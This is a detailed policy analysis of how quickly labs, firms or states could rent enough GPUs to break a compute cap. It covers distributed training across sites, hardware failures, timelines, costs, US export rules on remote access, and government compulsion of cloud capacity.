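Google tested its method on two generations of TPUs whose speeds differed by 18%, and added another 10% of random variation. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. When the groups didn't wait, that share rose to 100%, but the average text score fell from 54.4% to 51.4%. A short grace period for late updates raised the score to 55.3% and kept the chips fully busy. The test used a small model, and the speed gap between an H100 and a B200 is far wider than 18%.

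Chips from different makers cause more trouble because they use different software to communicate. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes first having to route data through the servers' ordinary processors, then building a more direct path that performed better. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues) presents a system for clusters with mixed hardware that don't train in step. Still, a renter in a hurry would do best to stick to Nvidia chips and one generation per site. Uniformity probably matters more than the brand. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

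Loose coupling suits a surge because the chips don't all have to arrive on the first day. Google simulated a run with four permanent groups of chips and up to twelve more that came and went. With the extra groups available for half the computation, training took 38% less time, compared with 20% less for ordinary data parallelism. A renter could start on the first site and add others as their contracts begin.

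Loose coupling also limits the damage from broken hardware. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stall all the others, and Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora* (2026). In Google's simulation of 300,000 chips, each failing once a year on average, ordinary training did useful work 80% of the time if it could continue without the failed parts, and 57% if it couldn't. With the chips in eight separate groups, the figure was 96%. The simulated failure rate is deliberately harsh, but even a renter with one huge site might gain from dividing its chips into groups.

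### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, which scattered chips do well because each group of chips can download the latest version of the model, work alone, and send back its attempts at the tasks as short pieces of text. For the trillion-parameter example, the download is 2 TB and takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The groups can keep working during the download if the reinforcement learning is asynchronous, because they can then use a version that is a few steps old.

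Prime Intellect, a company that specializes in decentralized training, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 by running inference on scattered chips and the training itself centrally. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part and that the scattered inference used four times as much compute as the central training. Mixing different chips does little harm in this setup because no group of chips has to wait for another.

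In the earlier example of a run split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning takes about 702 million of the 878 million H100-hours. If four-fifths of that time is inference, scattered chips can do about 562 million hours of the work. The remaining 316 million hours still need fast networks. That is only 10% less than the 351 million hours for a run that is all pretraining, so reinforcement learning adds a lot of work that scattered chips can do but barely reduces the size of the main cluster.

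A renter that already has a strong pretrained model can skip pretraining. Reinforcement learning over 60 days would then take about 98,000 H100s on fast networks plus 390,000 scattered ones. An established lab might already own the 98,000 and rent only the scattered chips. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so a developer with a choice may still prefer one cluster.

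### Three ways to fill an order for 200,000 chips

At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s can finish the reference run in 73 days if communication causes no loss. The table applies Epoch's 1.5-fold penalty for every eightfold increase in the number of groups. For ten sites, the better case uses Google's result of no loss. The table leaves out time spent waiting for network links.

| | One site of 200,000 | Ten sites of 20,000 | 2,000 lots of 100 |
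|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute needed | none | 0 to 57% | about 340% |
| Length of the reference run | 73 days | 73 to 115 days | about 320 days |
| Closest precedent | Grok 4 and similar runs | Google's 12-billion-parameter test | Covenant-72B |

An order for one large site is the only kind with a proven record at this scale, though finding a seller is still a problem. The engineering is hard but familiar. Nvidia trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of its GB300 chips, and going from 4,096 chips to that number kept 98.2% of the speed per chip, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). That is Nvidia's own result, and a surge needs far more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data inside a cluster begins to limit training at about 2e28 FLOP, 40 times the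 reference run.

An expert team could probably train one model across ten sites of 20,000 chips each, though nobody has shown this publicly. If the sites exchanged the whole trillion-parameter model every 24 steps, as in Google's experiments, each site would need roughly 40 gigabits per second of bandwidth in each direction. That is far more than Google used for its 12-billion-parameter test, but far less than ordinary data parallelism requires. To be sure of finishing in 60 days despite a 57% penalty, the renter would need about 380,000 H100s instead of 244,000. The renter would also need people who have run such a system before, and most of them seem to work at Google or a few small companies.

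Thousands of small lots can't realistically do the reference run today. Covenant required eight B200s to hold a 72-billion-parameter model, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 110. It would need well over 200 H100s, which each have less than half the memory of a B200, so a lot of 100 H100s couldn't hold one copy. The renter would have to train a smaller model or split each copy between several lots, where slow links hurt training most. Small lots are useful mainly for the inference part of reinforcement learning.

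Much smaller runs on scattered chips can already threaten a very low compute cap. Training Covenant-72B took about half of the 1e24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and well over the 1e22 FLOP above which they would require monitoring. A lab might need 20,000 to 80,000 H100s to match the frontier of mid-2025. These would fill only one to four of the ten sites, so the penalty for splitting the run would be small.

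## The time from signed contract to trained model

The third premise is that the work can be done in weeks. In the earlier comparison of renting with building, the renter had three weeks to get its chips working. That is optimistic, because the renter starts with a large set of machines that have never run its software.

### From first contact to a working cluster

The renter first has to find a seller and agree on terms. There seems to be no public figure for how long this takes for an order of 200,000 chips, and the public record of Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 begins with the announcement. A lab that already knows the seller might need three weeks, but this is a guess. In the spring of 2026, sellers had little reason to hurry. According to SemiAnalysis, they could pick a contract's start and end dates to suit their own inventory, and smaller labs were agreeing to pay more than 20% in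 advance. For the reference run, 20% is about $210 million. The payment should take only days if the money is ready.

The renter then needs access to the GPUs. In *Colossus 1*, a timeline of the site, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using it on June 1, 2026, 26 days after the announcement. This is the best precedent for handing over a large running site, although the date is based on Anthropic's forecast that it would get access within the month. Other renters may wait longer. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) warn in their guide to renting GPUs, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, that late deliveries are widespread, and they advise customers to insist on an exact delivery date and an escape clause.

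The cluster then needs a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Some providers have one ready on the first day, and a customer who has to install it may lose several days. The largest labs often lease bare machines and do this work themselves, because they have the engineers to tune the software for their own needs.

Acceptance tests can take much longer if the cluster is new. Patel and colleagues recommend at least three to four weeks of burn-in, which means running the whole cluster hard at high temperature so that weak parts fail before the customer arrives. A renter who takes over a running site can skip most of this, because the previous tenant's work has already exposed the weak parts, but should still test the network. Patel and colleagues estimate that halving the speed at which chips combine their results cuts utilization by about 10% for a model with around 70 billion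 parameters, and by 15 to 20% for a smaller mixture of experts.

Moving the data is rarely a bottleneck for a text model. The trillion-parameter example needs about 83 trillion tokens, which take up 332 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry that in about seven and a half hours. Ten petabytes of images and video would take over nine days, but most large providers let customers upload data before the lease starts.

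### Software and people

Adapting software to unfamiliar hardware is harder to schedule. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how a South Korean company trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200s soon after the chips came out. Standard tools did not yet fully support the B200, so the team had to patch them. Speed per chip fell by over a fifth when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, until the team reorganized how the servers shared the model. Loading the data took more than eight hours at every start before a rewrite cut this to about eight minutes.

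These and other fixes raised training speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second, apparently per GPU. Training on Upstage's 20 trillion tokens would have taken 121 days at the first speed and 67 at the second. The company had planned for three months, so without the fixes it would have been about a month late. Several of the fixes are now in public software, so a renter of H100s in late 2026 would run into fewer unexpected problems.

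A surge renter needs a trial on the full cluster, because small tests can miss problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyzes the 504-GPU cluster on which Upstage trained the model. A storage bottleneck appeared only at about 60 servers, after tests on two to four had shown nothing wrong. Finding the cause took data from five organizations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier. With 200,000 H100s, a trial a hundredth the size of the reference run takes about 18 hours, and one a tenth the size takes a week.

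The number of people needed is easier to document for small runs than for large ones. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list a core team of 11 and three technical leads. They trained on up to 512 B200s in a German cloud that opened in February 2026, starting on March 24, between three and seven weeks after it opened. They copied the design of an Nvidia model, partly because existing software could already run it efficiently. They trained with Nvidia's software, which supported the design reliably, instead of extending their own.

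Their run is a useful guide to what a competent newcomer can expect. It used about 253,000 GPU-hours, which would take 21 days on all 512 chips, but it lasted 50 days. Some of the gap may be because the run used fewer chips at times. Counting only the parameters active for each token, the run took about 5e23 FLOP, which implies about 25% utilization. The reference run is a thousand times larger.

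A newcomer can rely on the provider's engineers, but few providers have experience running large clusters. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues considered CoreWeave the only cloud company besides the hyperscalers that could reliably operate clusters of more than 10,000 H100s. More providers have probably learned to do this since, but a renter who uses ten providers will still get some weak ones.

### Failures and checkpoints

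To protect a run against broken chips, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of everything the run needs to continue. After a failure, the system identifies and isolates the fault, then resumes from the latest checkpoint (*MoFa*, 2025). The run loses the work done since that checkpoint plus the time it takes to restart.

A checkpoint for the trillion-parameter example would be about 14 terabytes, because it includes the optimizer's running averages for each parameter. At the average speeds Lablup measured, saving it would take about six minutes and loading it a minute and a half. Many systems save in the background while training continues.

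According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of the 419 interruptions in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, but automated recovery kept the run productive over 90% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta.

| Cluster | GPUs | Average time between failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per day | Share of time spent training |
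|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 0.47 | over 90% |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.29 | 95–97% |
| Meta at its largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 0.80 | 44%, or 80% with a new method |
| Upstage's cluster, 2025 | 504 | 3.2 days | 0.61 | – |

The rates assume eight GPUs per server, and the operators didn't all count failures in the same way. Even so, Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is surprising, because the rate of the 32,000-GPU job would imply one every 50 minutes. Perhaps the largest cluster was newer. Other teams have seen failures become rarer as they replaced bad parts. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) credits stricter replacement standards, among other measures, for an average of four days between hardware failures later in the run. A surge rental may end before failures become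 that rare.

A large cluster also restarts more slowly. Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart training on 100,000 GPUs. Finding replacement machines could take five minutes unless spares were ready. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first training step took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, only 8 of every 18 minutes were left for training.

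Meta's new method divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cut the average stall to three minutes and raised productive time to 80%. Meta found no significant harm to the finished model, but it extrapolated that result from tests on 256 GPUs.

Reconnecting could take much longer for a renter without Meta's software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that Meta's communication library cut training startup time by a factor of up to 11 at 96,000 GPUs. If the 200 seconds grew by that factor, reconnecting alone would take 37 minutes, and a cluster that failed every 18 minutes would keep failing before training could resume. Nvidia has probably improved its standard library since, but a newcomer would still be wise to divide its chips into groups from the start.

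Some faults don't stop the run. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In a two-month run, a few such investigations could easily use up a week.

### Losing spot capacity in mid-run

Spot customers may get only a minute's notice before losing their chips, and Patel and colleagues say that nobody uses spot capacity for training. The interruption itself is fairly cheap, though. Suppose a renter has 200,000 H100s at $3 an hour each, 20,000 of them spot, and saves a checkpoint every half hour. When the spot chips disappear, the run loses an average of 15 minutes of work and up to 30 minutes restarting, which costs about $450,000.

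The missing chips matter more, because if the renter can't replace them, the rest of the run takes 11% longer, or about five extra days if the loss comes halfway through a 90-day run. If all 200,000 chips were rented on spot terms and the provider reclaimed them, the renter would need to find another 200,000. It would still have its checkpoint, which it could copy to another provider in about 20 minutes over a 100-gigabit link.

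Chips that are available only part of the time can still be useful. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the project used night and weekend windows on a shared public supercomputer for part of its training. A renter with the same chips for 12 hours each weeknight and all weekend would have them for 64% of the week, so a 73-day run would take 114 days.

### Two timelines for the reference run

The first renter is an experienced lab that takes over one running site with 200,000 H100s. Its code already works on these chips and reaches 40% utilization while training. Training takes 73 days without interruptions, or 91 days if the chips train only 80% of the time, as in Meta's best result at 100,000 GPUs. It would take 77 days if the lab could match the 95% of Meta's smaller job.

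The second renter is a newcomer that leases 20,000 H100s at each of ten sites. It signs the first lease after four weeks and the last after ten, and the last site is new enough to need three weeks of burn-in. Utilization is 30%. Each site is slightly larger than the Llama 3 cluster, so 90% productive time is a reasonable assumption. The main run takes 108 days if splitting it between sites doesn't slow it down, and 170 days if splitting makes it 57% longer.

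| Step | Experienced lab, one site | Newcomer, ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sellers, negotiating and paying | days 0–21 | days 0–70 |
| Access, network set-up and acceptance tests | days 21–47 | days 28–91 |
| Moving data and adapting software | days 21–47 | days 28–91 |
| Trial runs | days 47–54 | days 91–112 |
| Main run | days 54–145 | from day 112 to between days 220 and 282 |
| Post-training | days 145–159 | 28 days |
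| Finished model | after 23 weeks | after 35 to 44 weeks |

The times for negotiation, trials and post-training are assumptions. The main run is the longest step in both cases. It takes up 57% of the lab's total time counted from the decision, and 66% counted from the signed contract. For the newcomer, its share is lower, between 44 and 55%, because procurement and preparation take much longer.

Some steps in the table already overlap. A newcomer could save more time by adding the later sites to a run already under way, which Epoch AI considers possible with some engineering effort. For every week that half the chips train before the rest arrive, the run finishes about half a week sooner. Post-training mostly has to wait for the finished base model, but the team can prepare the tasks and practice on earlier checkpoints.

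For a 2026-style model, the table's weakest assumption is probably the one about post-training. Upstage first trained its model on worked solutions, then ran two phases of reinforcement learning, one for reasoning and one for human preferences and safety. A party in a hurry might skip most of the last phase. But in the earlier example, split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, 200,000 H100s would need 183 days for the whole job even without stoppages. The lab would have to move much of that work to other chips to stay near its 23 weeks.

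### The builder's timeline

The reported 122 days for the first phase of Colossus is close to what satellite images show. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and estimates that 100,000 H100s were running by September 2, 131 days later. xAI saved time by converting an old Electrolux factory. Colossus didn't reach 200,000 GPUs until February 17, 2025, almost ten months after construction started.

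Suppose a builder repeats this schedule, starts the reference run on the first 100,000 chips after a week of trials, and adds the second 100,000 when they arrive. With the same utilization and productive time as the renting lab, the builder finishes the main run on day 310, and two weeks of post-training bring the total to 46 weeks. The renting lab has a model 20 weeks after signing the contract. Renting therefore saves about half a year even against one of the fastest builders, and the builder's 46 weeks don't include the time to find a building and order the chips.

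### What "within weeks" would require

More chips shorten the main run but not the other steps, which take 68 days in the lab's timeline. With more than about 270,000 H100s, those steps take longer than the main run. With all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the main run would take about 12 days, but the finished model would still take 80 days.

The lab can also test its code, prepare the data and lease the site for serving users before it decides to break the cap, and a loose agreement would allow all of this. Breakout time then includes only a week of trials, the main run and two weeks of post-training.

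| Deadline after the decision | H100s needed if the lab starts from nothing | H100s needed if lease, code and data are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | impossible | 522,000 |
| 12 weeks | 1.1 million | 290,000 |
| 16 weeks | 415,000 | 201,000 |
| 20 weeks | 254,000 | 154,000 |

These numbers are based on chips training 80% of the time at any scale. Larger clusters fail more often, so the figures for the shortest deadlines, which need the largest clusters, are probably too low. Even a lab with everything ready would need about twice the computing power of Colossus 1 to finish in eight weeks.

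Starting from an earlier checkpoint might shorten the run further. If a cap allowed runs of up to 1e26 FLOP, a lab could train legally up to that limit, save the checkpoint, and later complete only the remaining four-fifths of the reference run. Reusing parts of an older model may help only a little. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in one test, copying some of the previous model's parameters cut the data needed to reach a given accuracy from 21.5 to 12.6 billion tokens. But that saving is less than 0.1% of the roughly 12 trillion tokens in the full run, and the test stopped too early to show whether the advantage keeps growing.

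The chip counts in the table scale with the size of the run. A prepared lab could meet the eight-week deadline with about 104,000 H100s for a run of 1e26 FLOP, which was probably enough to match Grok 4 soon after its release. It would need 2.6 million H100s for a run at the extrapolated frontier of 2.5e27 FLOP.

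## Firms and states as renters: money, legal access and compulsion

The fourth premise is that the renter can pay and that sellers accept it as a customer. A leading lab such as Anthropic already rents on this scale. A rich firm with no lab, such as an oil company or investment bank, has the money but has never trained a large model. The United States and China have large domestic cloud companies that they can order to supply GPUs. Most other states have no such companies and would have to rent from foreign ones.

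### The bill for the reference run

At $3 an hour, the reference run costs $1.05 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, so the run costs about as much as ten days of those payments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. At that rate, the run would have cost OpenAI less than three weeks' revenue. Large firms outside AI could afford it too, since every company in the Fortune Global 500 takes in more than $30 billion a year.

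The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its military, China $314 billion and Sweden $12 billion. The run would cost about 0.1% of the American figure, 0.3% of the Chinese and 9% of the Swedish.

A renter in a hurry would probably pay more than the ordinary price.

| Terms | Bill for the reference run |
|---|---|
| $3 per H100-hour, no minimum term | $1.05 billion |
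| Google's price per GPU at SpaceX | $1.8 billion |
| 200,000 H100s at $3, six-month minimum | $2.6 billion |
| Paying a lab for the sales it loses | $3.2 billion |
| Google's price and a six-month minimum | $4.3 billion |
| Markup on restricted chips in China | $4.7 billion |

In the rows with Google's price, each Google GPU counts as 2.3 H100s. The $3.2 billion is the earlier estimate of a lab's lost sales.

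The last row is based on Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, citing Bloomberg, describes contracts from August 2026 for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the US bans from sale to China. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350% above the US rate. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. The table assumes that rents rise in proportion to server value.

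Prepayment affects the renter's upfront cash needs more than the price. In another deal, for chips in Indonesia, Moonshot agreed to pay about half in advance, compared with a typical 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). On the six-month lease in the table, half would be $1.3 billion and 15% would be $390 million. The renter would also risk losing some of that money if the chips arrived late or a government blocked the deal.

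Because neoclouds borrow against their leases, an unknown renter would also have to satisfy the neocloud's lenders. The renter could offer a guarantee from a bank or a richer company, but that would involve a fee and take time to arrange. Otherwise it might have to pay the whole rent in advance.

None of this would stop a leading lab, a large company or a rich state. Even $4.7 billion is only about six weeks of Anthropic's fee to SpaceX. But it would be more than a third of Sweden's military budget, so a small state might hesitate.

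### Whether sellers would accept the customer

SpaceX's leases show that a seller will rent to a leading lab, at least when the lease is legal. A rich firm with no lab could probably find a seller too if it paid enough in advance, because the seller earns the same rent whether or not the model turns out well. The firm's bigger handicap is that it has no team or tested recipe. The newcomer in the earlier timeline needed 35 to 44 weeks, even with people who could already run a split training job.

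Money and state backing don't guarantee access. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the US government forced the Emirati AI company G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, in 2024. If G42 had refused, it would have lost its supply of Nvidia chips, and Microsoft would not have invested $1.5 billion in it.

Cloud companies also depend on their chip supplier. Nvidia told customers in 2026 that it would not sell chips to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarized in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips can hardly ignore this warning. Under a compute cap, Nvidia could presumably set a similar condition on very large rentals of any kind, without waiting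 for a new law.

### How renting escaped the export rules

US export law mainly controls goods, software and technology when someone ships them abroad or transfers them to someone else. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the cloud company still owns it. The customer sends in code and data and gets back results.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had long advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this rule did not clearly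 cover cases where a Chinese company received only a chip's computing power. Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent the best chips even though they could not buy them.

The US government has tried to close this gap in several ways.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Make US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers and report some large training runs | Apparently never finalized |
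| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Require licenses for chip exports worldwide | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over remote access | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
| BIS interim final rule | Require licenses for chips in data centers that give Chinese and some other companies large amounts of computing | In force since November 19, 2026 |

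The 2024 proposal is the closest of these to a general know-your-customer rule. It would have required providers to find out who was behind a foreign customer, and to report when such a customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would have covered only foreign customers, so an American lab or firm could have rented as before.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A policy brief from the research group IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, criticizes the Senate's version for defining cloud services too narrowly.

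### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted before the Senate did. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue.

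BIS rates a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The rule applies above a total of 12 million, which is about 758 H100s. The 30-day order is more than 640 times as large. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would take 53 years to complete the reference run, but only 39 days to complete a run of 1e24 FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore reach the cap that Scher and colleagues propose without anyone needing a license under this part of the rule.

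A Chinese renter might try to stay below the limit at each of hundreds of providers. However, the limit also applies to linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together would probably count as linked.

The rule also covers existing clusters, which are the ones a surge renter needs. A data center that switches from permitted customers to Chinese ones above the limit needs a license first, even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the wait could use up the weeks that a surge allows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers training a model for a restricted company.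 A Chinese company therefore can't easily get around the rule by having an acceptable firm rent the chips and do the training. Suppliers have to ask who a data center's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

One exception that could help a renter is that no license is needed for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could plausibly rent a large cluster for that purpose. Using the cluster to train a language model would break the rule, but the rental contract would look the same either way.

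The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in it, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers. BIS also claims that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

The bigger weakness for a compute cap is that the rule depends on where the customer's parent company is based. An American lab, a Swiss bank or the Japanese government could rent half a million H100s in Texas without a license from BIS. To make cloud companies refuse such orders, an agreement would need a rule based on the size and purpose of the rental.

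### What Chinese firms have rented abroad

Chinese companies had strong reasons to rent abroad quickly and in large amounts, and until November 2026 this was mostly legal, so their deals are good evidence of what a determined renter can get. The table counts every Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s.

| Renter | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Stage when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 83,000 | planned, first payments made |
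| ByteDance | Indonesia | over 7,000 B200s | 16,000 | under consideration |
| Tencent | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 14,000 | agreed |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 GB200s | 5,300 | agreed |
| ByteDance | Norway | over 2,000 B200s | 4,600 | access obtained |

The five total about 123,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the 30-day order, and most of that capacity was still only planned. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster is by far the largest, and it alone would take nearly six months to complete the reference run.

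Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a deal that was far from a surge rental. The supplier, Aolani, had leased H100s to ByteDance since February 2025 but owned only about $100 million worth of hardware. The new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion and still had to be bought and installed, so ByteDance was in effect paying Aolani to build new capacity.

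INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, got its chips in a similar way. Its Indonesian supplier bought them only after finding a Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Moonshot signed its Indonesian contract in 2026 for a cluster that would start work in 2027 at the earliest. No public record shows a Chinese company taking over tens of thousands of chips already running abroad within weeks.

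Contracts worth billions can also involve fairly few chips at a time. Nscale, a British neocloud, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). That is nearly three times the rent for the reference run, but if the leases last three years at $3 per H100-hour, they pay for only about 38,000 H100-equivalents.

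The deals also show that a customer's name may reveal little about who owns it. ByteDance rented the Norwegian chips through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale's filings for a US share sale didn't mention ByteDance directly. The new rule is meant to address such arrangements by taking the customer's ultimate parent company into account.

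The rule worked quickly in at least one case. BIS announced it on November 15, and by November 19 Moonshot had dropped its $150 million Indonesian deal, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot had earlier also looked for clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe, mainly for inference. Its quick withdrawal from the Indonesian deal suggests that sellers or renters take the rule seriously, despite any legal weaknesses.

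### What the US government could order

A government can compel large cloud companies on its territory to supply it. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to prioritize orders he considers necessary for national defense. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. A company generally has to accept a priority order from the government or its contractor if the buyer meets the company's normal price and terms. The regulations usually give the company two to three weeks to answer, and less in an emergency.

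The act also protects companies from claims by the customers they have to displace. In a surge, the government could therefore pay ordinary rent instead of $3.2 billion to cover a tenant's lost sales, and the tenant would bear the loss.

No president appears to have used the Defense Production Act to take over cloud capacity for a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report large runs, a much smaller demand. A company could argue in court that breaking an international agreement isn't necessary for national defense, but courts usually defer to presidents on such questions. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so they may not be available when a president wants them.

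Chips would be plentiful. If the five largest American owners still have 71% of the world's AI computing power, they own about 23 million H100-equivalents, and the 30-day order would take about 2% of them. The government could also choose a single large site with a fast network, which would satisfy the second premise as well as the first.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, so a president could not use it to order the engineers who know how to train a frontier model to do the work. They could resign, so the president would need a willing lab as well as a cluster.

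### What Beijing could direct

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources after it declares a mobilization. Beijing would probably not need to invoke it, because state-owned telecom companies run some of the country's largest clouds and private cloud companies depend on the goodwill of regulators. In 2026 Beijing blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, although Chinese labs badly wanted better chips. So it could presumably also tell a cloud company which customer to serve first.

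How many chips it could direct is much less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centers at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States, but these totals include data centers without accelerators. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers put China's share of their computing power at about 15%. That share of today's working accelerators would be 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and the 30-day order would take a tenth of them. If China's share has fallen to 5%, the order would take almost a third.

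Even a reliable total would not show whether the chips can train one model together. Chinese clouds use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers alongside several generations of Nvidia's, and Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators. Beijing might have to link several sites, which would take extra work. It would be easier to start with the country's largest hyperscaler, which leases about a fifth of national data center capacity.

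### Whether a compelled lease is still renting

A priority order under the Defense Production Act is close to an ordinary rental. The government hires running chips for a limited time at the usual price, but without the seller's consent. If a state takes the chips permanently or without paying, that is requisition rather than renting.

Whether chips are obtained by consent or by compulsion hardly matters to the other parties to a compute cap, because the same chips start training just as soon. But it greatly changes the estimate of how many chips are available. A renter that needs consent can get perhaps 20,000 to 160,000 unsold H100-equivalents, plus whatever an owner or tenant agrees to give up. A government that can compel can draw on millions, and a tight rental market does little to protect against that.

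A state without large cloud companies can also compel access to chips if foreign companies have built data centers on its soil. Malaysia is the clearest example. According to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026), Aolani plans up to 580 megawatts there by 2027. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 30-day order. But most of this planned capacity rests on letters of intent, and chip exports to Malaysia now need a US license unless the recipient has an American parent. A government that seized a cluster would also need the operator's staff and passwords, and it could expect to lose its supply of new chips.

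| Renter | Can it pay? | Would sellers accept it? | Can it compel? | H100-equivalents within weeks, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | yes | yes, if the law allows | no | 20,000 to 160,000, or up to 490,000 if an owner gives up enough of its sites |
| Rich firm with no lab | yes | probably, with a large prepayment | no | probably tens of thousands |
| State with large clouds | yes | it need not ask | yes | about 23 million for the US, perhaps 1.6 to 4.8 million for China |
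| State without them | most could | only if the sellers' governments agree | only on its own soil | tens of thousands at most, if it hosts them |

The ranges for states are the stocks of chips they could draw on, not clusters ready to train one model. The lab's upper figure depends on finding an owner in the position SpaceX was in during June 2026. By December, SpaceX had rented those chips to Anthropic.

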